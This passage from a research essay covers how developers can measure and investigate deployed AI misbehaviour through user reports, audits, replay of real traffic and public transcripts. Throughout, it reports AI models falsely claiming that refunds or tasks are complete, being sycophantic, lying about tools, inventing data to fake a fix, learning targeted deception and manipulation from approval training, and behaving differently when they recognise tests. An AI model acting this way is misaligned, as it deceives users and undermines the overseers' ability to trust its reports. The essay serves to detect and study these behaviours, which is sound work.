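The informed model also used an accurate average response rate for satisfied users, which a real developer might lack. Its assumed average was 7 percent, exactly the average in the simulation, where rates ranged evenly from 2 to 12 percent. When the model's assumptions were wrong, as in the first row of the table, it did worse than the plain average. A ratio of 9.5 would also have been quite unlikely under the model's assumptions.

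The study suggests setting these assumptions by taking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts from the company's dashboard and supposing that about half of all answers are good. In the example with 170 thumbs-up and 330 thumbs-down, this gives a *k* of 1.94. But putting 1.94 into the formula gives a quality of 50 percent, which is the starting guess. The researchers say their margins are wide enough to absorb a wrong guess. Wide margins protect against false precision, but the developer still can't tell whether the agent's quality is 34 or 83 percent.

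The study also recommends checking the result against a small set of human-graded answers. Grading 200 randomly chosen chats gives a deployer a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, much narrower than the model's interval. The deployer can then work out *k* from the graded chats and use ratings to follow changes until the next check.

Real feedback is harder to correct than simulated feedback. At the middle setting, simulated users rated 17 percent of answers, while the study puts the usual rate in commercial systems at 0.5 to 5 percent. The simulated users also always rated correctly, whereas a customer may click thumbs-up on a false refund message. The study used GPT-4's scores as the ground truth, and those scores can favour longer answers.

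The method's main limitation for alignment research is that it estimates average quality, so it can miss rare errors. An error in 0.4 percent of chats lowers the average by at most 0.4 points. When the correction used outside knowledge, its smallest error was ten times that size.

### How much drug safety reporting misses

To find out how often an agent deletes files or invents refunds, a developer needs reports that describe the behaviour. Drug regulators have long used similar spontaneous reports, in which doctors and patients describe suspected side effects.

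Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

If 6 percent of cases get reported, 30 reports imply 500 cases. But the reporting rates in the middle half of the studies imply anywhere from 167 to 1,500 cases, so the typical reporting rate is a poor guide to how common any particular side effect is.

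Doctors don't reliably report serious cases either. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85 percent of cases still went unreported. Canada's reporting programme received only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

Newer evidence from Switzerland is similar, although Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions. From 2018 to 2022, four hospitals sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, searched the hospitals' records and estimated that drug reactions caused roughly 500 admissions a year. That implies a reporting rate of at most 3.6 percent, because the 18 reports included reactions that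 didn't lead to an admission.

There seems to be no comparable figure for AI models. Professionals at these hospitals report fewer than one serious case in twenty despite a legal duty to report, so it would be optimistic to assume that deployers, who have no such duty, do much better.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Spontaneous reports don't reveal how many people took a drug without trouble. Regulators partly get round this by comparing the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about all the others. A developer could do the same with model versions:

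| | Reports that mention deleted files | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| Other versions | 60 | 3,000 | 2% |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, here 10 / 2 = 5. It doesn't depend directly on how many people use each version. If the new version had ten times as many users and they reported at the same rate, it would have 400 reports of deleted files out of 4,000, and the ratio would still be 5.

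Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, further investigated any pair of drug and suspected side effect that had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and it is about 76 for the deleted files. They found 481 pairs that met these criteria in British reports on 15 new drugs. Of these, 70 percent were known side effects, 13 percent probably came from the patient's illness and 17 percent needed further evaluation.

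The jobs users give a model can distort reports about it, much as patients' illnesses can distort reports about a drug. If programmers choose a new version of a model for large clean-up jobs, they will see more deleted files even if it is no more careless than the old one. Regulators sometimes compare only drugs for the same condition. The developer could likewise compare only reports from similar jobs, but this can hide a fault that is common in those jobs.

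The ratio doesn't give the rate at which a behaviour occurs. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, warn that many published studies treat it as if it did. If the new version fixed most other faults, deleted files could rise from 2% of reports (40 of 2,000) to 10% (40 of 400) without the agent deleting any more files.

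A low ratio doesn't prove that a version is safe either. If every version deletes files equally often, the ratio will be about 1 no matter how often that is. A large number of reports about one behaviour can also lower the ratio for another. If 2,000 people report that the new version keeps mentioning goblins, its 40 reports of deleted files become 40 out of 2,400 instead of 40 out of 400, and the ratio falls from 5 to 0.8.

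#### When publicity produces the signal

Publicity can produce the same table as a real fault. Suppose the new version is no worse than the others and has drawn 368 reports, 8 of them about deleted files. That is 2.2 percent, for a ratio of 1.1. Now suppose that before those reports came in, a programmer's post about losing a week's work to the new version had spread widely and made people who lost files five times as likely to report it. The developer would have received 40 reports about deleted files and the same 360 about everything else, for a ratio of 5, even though the number of deletions was the same.

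New Zealand had a surge of this kind in 2018. The year before, the government's drug-buying agency had moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, which officials described as pharmaceutically identical. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects before and after the press took up patients' complaints:

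| | Before any coverage | During print coverage | During television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 6 | 25.5 | 79 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television news had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the news had not mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. A news story about a coding agent deleting files can lead users to blame the agent for files they lost themselves, but it can't make the agent delete more files in the way that expectation can make people feel worse.

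A large enough surge in reports about one product can also distort the figures for others. After heavy coverage of a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox in 2017, French patients reported about 32,000 side effects from it, or 42 percent of all those the country collected that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Comparing another drug's reports with those for all other drugs that year therefore largely meant comparing them with reports about Levothyrox.

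Cutroneo and colleagues recommend tracking the ratio over time when publicity might explain a signal, though they note that recent studies have found publicity less important than people once thought. In the deleted-files example, the developer would recalculate the ratio using only reports that arrived before the post. If that ratio was already 5, the post can't have caused it.

### Counting with two overlapping channels

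Capture-recapture can estimate how many cases went unreported. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose customers' support tickets reveal 120 separate incidents in which a coding agent deleted a file it should have kept. An automated scan of the same month's transcripts finds 80, and 24 incidents appear in both. The scan found 24 of the 120 incidents in the tickets, or 20 percent. If it found 20 percent of all incidents as well, its 80 must be a fifth of the total, so there were 400:

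total = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

Together the two channels found 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 incidents, so both missed about 224 of the estimated 400. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes that total uncertain by roughly 110 in either direction.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which uses this formula, lists four conditions for it:

- The two sources are independent, so that appearing in one does not change a case's chance of appearing in the other.
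- Researchers can tell which cases in the two sources are the same.
- Every case has the same chance of being found.
- The population does not change between the two counts.

A developer can meet the last condition by looking at a single month. Matching cases requires something like a request ID in both records, which a rating without customer details may not have. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

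The way the developer's staff set up the scan can change the estimate even when the number of real incidents stays the same. If they tune the scan on examples from the tickets, it will tend to find incidents that customers have already reported. The overlap might then rise from 24 to 48, and the estimate would fall to 120 × 80 / 48 = 200. If they instead save effort by leaving out most sessions that already have a ticket, the overlap might fall to 12, and the estimate would rise to 800.

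The estimate can be too low even when the channels don't influence each other, if some incidents are easier for both to find. Suppose the agent deleted 1,100 files, 100 of them obviously important and 1,000 that users would hardly miss. Tickets reveal 60 percent of the obvious deletions and 6 percent of the subtle ones, and the scan finds 40 percent and 4 percent. The channels again find 120 and 80 incidents, and on average they share 26.4, of which 24 are obvious and 2.4 subtle. The estimate is about 364, a third of the true number.

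With only two channels, researchers can't tell from the counts whether either condition holds, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources, which let researchers test for some kinds of dependence. A developer could add a survey of randomly chosen users as the third source.

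When obvious cases are easier to find in every channel, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* took a similar approach to whooping cough, using a lower-bound estimator because doctors are less likely to test for and report mild cases. For AI agents, the missing cases would probably include the ones that most interest alignment researchers. If the agent had deleted another 10,000 files in ways that neither customers nor the scan could detect, the formula would give the same answer.

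### Random audits by deployers

If nobody reports a behaviour, correcting the reports can't show how common it is. Zero reports multiplied by any correction for under-reporting is still zero, and capture-recapture can't produce an estimate when both channels found nothing. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, someone has to examine cases that nobody complained about.

Deployers are best placed to do this because they can compare what an agent said with what happened. The customer-service company could draw a random sample of 1,000 chats in which a refund was queued, and check the agent's message in each against the refund tool's result and the payment records. If it found four false confirmations, the estimated rate would be 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 1.0 percent. If it found none, the rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. Either way, the company could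 tell the developer how many chats it checked and how many contained false confirmations, without sharing customers' transcripts.

In the Swiss hospital study, Weber and colleagues used diagnosis codes to pick out likely cases from about 23,500 admissions, then read 814 patient records and confirmed 200 drug reactions. Screening a record took a median of one minute, and preparing a report on a confirmed case took eight. At one minute each, screening 1,000 chats would take about 17 hours.

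A deployer could also use software to flag suspicious chats, but it should read some of the unflagged ones too. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 chats, and staff read 500 flagged chats and 500 unflagged ones. If they find 50 failures among the flagged chats and one among the unflagged, they can estimate about 200 failures in all the flagged chats and about 196 in the rest. A company that read only flagged chats would then miss perhaps half of its failures, though the second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case.

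Reviewers also miss failures, especially when an agent gives a plausible account of its work. The company can estimate how often by mixing, say, 20 invented failures into the sample. If reviewers catch 15, they probably miss about a quarter of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to spot. Reviewers should also have time to note anything odd in a chat, because a checklist covers only the behaviours that someone thought to put on it.

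Choosing chats at random removes the bias within a company's sample, but not the bias in which companies take part. Companies that volunteer for audits probably test their agents more carefully than most, so their failure rates may be lower. The developer could instead invite a random sample of its customers, pay them for the work and publish how many refused. It would still learn little about the companies that refused, but it would know what share of the invited companies they were.

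Audits can also show how much ordinary reports miss. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with side effects per 10,000 doses used in an actively monitored study. A developer could make a similar comparison. Suppose ten deployers together handle 500,000 chats with queued refunds in a month, and their audits find false confirmations in 0.4 percent of them, which implies 2,000 false confirmations. If the developer received reports of four through its ordinary channels, it learned of one in every 500.

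At a rate of one report per 500 cases, the developer could estimate that ten reports of the same behaviour from its other customers represented about 5,000 cases. The true number is probably higher, because companies that agree to audits are likely to report more readily than others. The rate would apply only to false refund confirmations, and it could change as soon as a widely read post made people check their refunds. To find out whether the agent was really giving false confirmations twice as often, the deployers would need to repeat the audit with about 5,800 chats each time, or 580 for each of the ten companies.

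## Using reports in alignment research

An audit can show how often the refund agent makes false confirmations. An alignment researcher at the developer would also want to know whether the model reports unfinished work as finished in other settings, why it does so, and whether the next model will do the same. The engineer's report is enough to start that work.

### Turning the refund report into a test

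The researcher first replaces the private data (the customer's name, the order number and the shop) with invented details, but keeps the tool's result, the order of the messages and the line "always reassure the customer". He then reruns the conversation many times to check whether the error still occurs, because a detail that looked irrelevant may have triggered it. If the error disappears, he can restore features of the original one at a time, for instance by inventing an order number of the same length.

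Next he writes down his suspicion that the model tells users an action is finished when the tool's result shows it isn't. This is specific enough to be disproved. He also decides in advance how to count borderline answers such as "your refund is on its way", since he might otherwise count them whichever way supports his suspicion.

A test made only of refund chats would say little about other work, so he writes 40 scenarios, including flight changes, medical appointments, file backups and bank transfers. Suppose the model makes false claims in 2 percent of runs on average, but the rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If he ran one scenario 2,000 times, he would know that scenario's rate precisely, but as an estimate of the average it would have a standard error of about 4 points. Running 40 scenarios 50 times each takes the same number of runs and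 gives a much smaller error:

√(4²/40 + 0.09) = 0.7 points

The first term comes from the choice of scenarios and the second from chance in the 2,000 runs.

A researcher will probably use another model to grade the answers, and its mistakes matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 40 of 10,000 answers contain a false claim. A grader that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others will produce 36 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones. Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers before anyone quotes a rate.

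Running the test on the developer's older models shows when the behaviour began, and running it on other companies' models shows whether one developer's training is likely the cause. If every model shows the behaviour, the cause may be something many developers share, such as training on ratings from people who could not see the tool's result.

To look for a cause, the researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation whether "queued for approval" means the money has been paid. If it often answers yes, it is misreading the phrase, and clearer training examples may be enough to fix the problem. If it answers no 99 percent of the time but still tells many customers their refunds have gone through, misreading can't explain most of the errors. He could then add a line saying the customer can see the payment record. A drop in false claims would suggest that the behaviour depends on whether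 anyone can check, which would worry an alignment researcher far more than a misunderstood phrase.

A fix also needs testing on cases where the action did succeed. Suppose he tries two fixes on scenarios that he kept out of the training data:

| Model | False claims when the action is unfinished | Wrong denials when the action is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Trained on accurate status messages | 0.3% | 0.6% |
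| Trained to avoid words like "complete" | 0.1% | 14% |

The last model does best on the behaviour the engineer reported, but it would leave many customers wondering about refunds they had already received.

If a fix works, the developer can run the test on every later release. The developer should occasionally replace some scenarios, because a model trained on them may do well only on those. The researcher should also tell the engineer which version contains the fix and ask her to count again. If she still finds about 12 false confirmations in 3,000 chats, the test doesn't reproduce the problem in her product.

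### Cases in which use led to a change

The best-documented recent case began with a random sample of conversations, and user reports came later. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an analysis in which automated graders, instead of staff, read conversations from the Claude.ai chat app. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives.

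A classifier then checked for sycophancy, for example by testing whether Claude kept its position when a user challenged it. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Users have little reason to report this. Someone who asks whether a dream was a sign and is told that it was will probably leave satisfied. The 38 percent depends on the classifier's standards, and people may disagree about how firmly an assistant should challenge someone's faith. Even so, thumbs ratings would have been very unlikely to reveal the pattern.

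Anthropic first worked on sycophancy in conversations about relationships, which made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, which they did most often when discussing relationships. Anthropic created invented training scenarios based on the ways people pushed back. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

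Anthropic built a sycophancy test from user reports, choosing conversations that people had shared through the thumbs buttons and in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier answers, then graded the next answer. This setup makes it harder for the model to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop, because much else had changed between the models. If some of the chosen conversations came from Opus 4.6, the test would also have been harder on Opus 4.6 than on Opus 4.7.

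In other cases, too, the people who noticed the problem were mostly the developer's staff or users of its own products. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and now measures how often new models do it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model for it, found the model producing broken tool calls.

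| Behaviour | Who noticed it, as far as is known | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic personal guidance from Claude | Anthropic, in a random sample | New training data and a stress test |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | OpenAI, in ChatGPT traffic | A behaviour to track in later models |
| Overfamiliar answers from GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT users | A check for verbal tics, which revealed the goblins |
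| Broken tool calls from Cursor's model | Cursor, in its own product | A change to the training rewards |
| Misbehaviour by the coding agent of the software company Replit | Public posts on X | An update to Replit's agent |

There seems to be no well-documented case in which a named API customer's report led a separate developer to build a new evaluation or change a model's training. Such cases may well exist without being documented, since customers want confidentiality and developers rarely explain where an idea for a test came from. The closest case involving a deployer is Replit's, but the known result was a change to Replit's own agent.

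Lists of serious incidents have the same gap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluator METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests, 21 in Anthropic's published system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared the other two anonymously. METR warns that public accounts often give very little information and that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. Outsiders can't tell from the list how much deployers contribute.

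### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI has a way to find misbehaviour without relying on complaints. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, and the team used the counts as forecasts. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

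The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, it replayed conversations that people had originally had with GPT-5.2. One category, "Misrepresenting Work Completion", covers answers in which the model claims to have finished a task when it has not, much like the refund message. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers:

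| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, almost exactly as the replay had predicted. The replay also predicted that calculator hacking would fall, but it rose, and the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. The team attributes most of the replay's largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to remove.

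The rate of 259 in 100,000, or about 0.26 percent, isn't directly comparable to the refund agent's 0.4 percent, though close, because the two have different denominators. OpenAI counted all answers, including many that didn't involve an action that could fail. The refund company counted only chats with a queued refund.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content had changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Overall, the replay was no more accurate than simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer than that guess in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially.

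OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The team revised them in April, after the model's release in March but before looking at the results it was trying to predict. The test was therefore still fair, but the revised forecasts could not have informed the release decision.

Replaying real conversations also reduces the chance that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether its own transcripts came from tests, it labelled 5.4 percent of real traffic as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed traffic and at least 98.9 percent of each group of conventional tests. Many of those conventional tests looked like exams or asked for a file with an obvious name. A researcher who writes refund scenarios by hand should therefore include the untidy parts of real chats, such as spelling mistakes and changes of subject.

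An agent such as the refund assistant is harder to replay because its next step depends on what its tools return, and an untested model with access to the real tools could send real payments. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and examples of earlier tool results. A model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. When the simulator didn't have this extra information, the figure was only 11.6 percent.

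OpenAI's main study excluded API traffic, but a deployer could use the same method on its own logs. Before switching models, the customer-service company could replay 3,000 chats up to the point where the refund tool returned "queued for approval", have the new model write the next message, and count how many messages falsely confirm the refund. It could send the developer only the count.

Even a very large replay will miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

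### Transcripts that people post in public

Outside researchers can also look for misbehaviour in conversations that users publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), it collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

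One model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post out of 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with two human reviewers' joint scores slightly more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other.

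Several incidents resemble the false refund message. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user it had saved some files and confirmed this twice when asked, but it had not, and the user lost the data. Another coding agent repeatedly said it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the fix appear to work. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. These users eventually noticed, so the collection probably contains few of the false claims that people still believe.

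Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, which the researchers gave to cases with only partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who had rejected the code.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so a general increase in complaints can't explain the rise. Wider use of agents could explain it, as could a greater readiness to post convincing evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations from a change in the models' behaviour.

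They also expect to miss many cases from professional developers, who often can't publish their employer's transcripts. The method is still useful for finding behaviour that nobody has tested for, and it doesn't require a developer's permission. A researcher who found the lost-files post could build a test from it, just as they could from the refund report.

### Which methods reach zero-retention traffic

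Under a zero-retention contract, the developer has no stored conversations to replay or analyse. The methods therefore differ in whether they can reach the deployers that handle the most sensitive work:

| Method | What researchers have used | API traffic under zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | ChatGPT traffic and OpenAI employees' coding sessions | Only if the deployer runs the replay on its own logs |
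| Privacy-preserving analysis | Claude.ai conversations and Claude Code sessions | Not from stored text |
| Public transcripts | Posts on X | Only what someone decides to publish |
| Deployers' reports | Whatever the sender includes | Yes, if the deployer has permission |
| Random audits | The deployer's own records | Yes, and the developer needs only the counts |

Some of the agents in the X study used OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose users probably access many of their models through an API. Public posts can therefore show some API use, but mostly by hobbyists and enthusiasts.

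A developer could also classify each answer as it passes through and keep only a running total. Anthropic already keeps its safety classifiers' results under zero-retention contracts, but there is no public sign that it or OpenAI counts false claims of completion this way.

A developer that can read a session's transcript may still be unable to tell whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions without data on what happened to the code afterwards. Its strictest measure of success required firm evidence in the transcript, such as saved work or passing tests, so an agent that had weakened the tests could have counted as successful. The study also excluded sessions that ran without a person, although many agents built by API customers work that way.

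### The danger of training on approval

A developer with millions of ratings could skip the tests and train its model to earn more thumbs-up. OpenAI included such ratings in the GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who later worked on OpenAI's replay study, had already shown with colleagues that the results could be much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small models on feedback from simulated users.

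In one experiment, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. If the model mentioned the error, the user tended to give negative feedback. After a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The refund case is very similar, so the researcher can look for the same cause in the model's training.

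In another experiment, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2 percent of the simulated users gave positive feedback when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change. An average satisfaction score would not have revealed the problem either.

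The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding conventional safety data did little for the therapy model, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. The team also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking experiment, this stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

Most of these experiments used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Similar models simulated most of the users, and the team had designed those users to reward bad behaviour. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted deception, but not how often it would do so with real customers.

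Later work with real users found milder problems of the same kind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of its messages. They kept the existing rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and added a reward for hearts, weighted either 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the higher weight raised it by 28 percent.

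The 28 percent rise in hearts amounts to only about three more per 10,000 messages, because the starting rate was so low. The chatbot also became more bubbly, and strong training for hearts could make it end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" According to the study's introduction, helpfulness and safety held up, but both scores fell in its results. The system that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. It might well give a low score to "your refund is waiting for approval" too.

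Users do not always respond better to a version with a higher predicted score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters to be engaging over 15 versions. Meta's scoring model rated the twelfth version's answers above the old ones 70.7 percent of the time on user traffic, well above the usual range. But users' engagement depth was 2.9 percent lower than with the version before. Meta concluded that it had trained too hard on a flawed measure, and began to treat unusually high scores as a warning.

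Cursor's model made broken tool calls because of a mistake in how the company collected feedback. Cursor updates the model as often as every five hours, using signals such as whether users keep the model's edits. It had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model was never penalised for them, and training favoured broken calls on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor noticed this and changed the reward.

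Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is plausible for code that visibly fails, but much less convincing for a message that falsely confirms a booking or refund, since the user is still happy when they give a rating.

One alternative is to reward several later outcomes instead of one immediate reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts separate user behaviours over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and train against it. For the refund agent, the most useful later outcome would be whether the money arrived, and the deployer would have to supply that information.

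### Proposals for a better loop

Developers and deployers could get more useful reports into research in several ways. Most are untested, so their benefits and drawbacks are matters of judgement.

A shared format, with fields like those in the refund example, would let a deployer send the same report to any developer or cloud platform. An intermediary could then combine reports from forty shops without rewriting them. The main drawback would be the time needed to agree on the fields and keep the categories up to date. A shared format would reduce the advantage of programmers who already know what to include, but it wouldn't help anyone notice a hidden fault. A long form with every field compulsory could also discourage small companies from reporting.

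Every three months, developers could also publish how many reports they received from API customers, how many they reproduced, and how many led to a new test or a change in training. This would take little work if they already recorded the outcomes. Customers who assume that nobody reads their reports might start sending them, and outsiders could see whether deployers' reports affect research. The additional reports would still cover only faults that people had noticed and blamed on the model. Developers might improve their figures by closing reports quickly, as bots do on public trackers, so they should also publish the share of senders who agreed that the problem was solved.

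Some deployers need protection more than encouragement to share transcripts. A developer could let only a few named reviewers read them, agree not to train on them and delete them after 90 days. It could also promise not to penalise the sender for minor policy breaches that reviewers saw. Anthropic already does not train on transcripts uploaded through its Claude Code survey. With such protections, hospitals and banks might contribute more cases, which would reduce the reports' bias towards low-stakes work. They would still need their customers' permission and would still report only what they had noticed. Offering all these protections would require secure systems, vetted staff and legal work, and the developer would lose some training data.

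Access for outside researchers would reduce a developer's control over which findings become public. The best evidence on how well such research could work comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. The resulting estimates of the models' behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and 63.9 percent of the time they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. Such predictions are useful but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

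Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the team hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. A newer collection that included agents using tools would be more valuable. It would also cost more, because someone would have to recruit participants and remove personal data from tool results as well as messages. Like WildChat, it would leave out people and companies that refuse to share.

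Paying panels of deployers to carry out random audits would do the most to reveal unnoticed faults in API products. If 50 deployers each checked 1,000 chats every three months, at one minute per chat and 60 euros an hour, this would cost about 200,000 euros a year, plus the time needed to find records and write up the results. The audits would reduce the bias towards obvious faults and towards customers who like to complain, but not the bias from companies that refuse to take part. A developer that could ask only one question should ask how often the agent reported a task as finished when it was not, because many deployers can check the answer against their own records.
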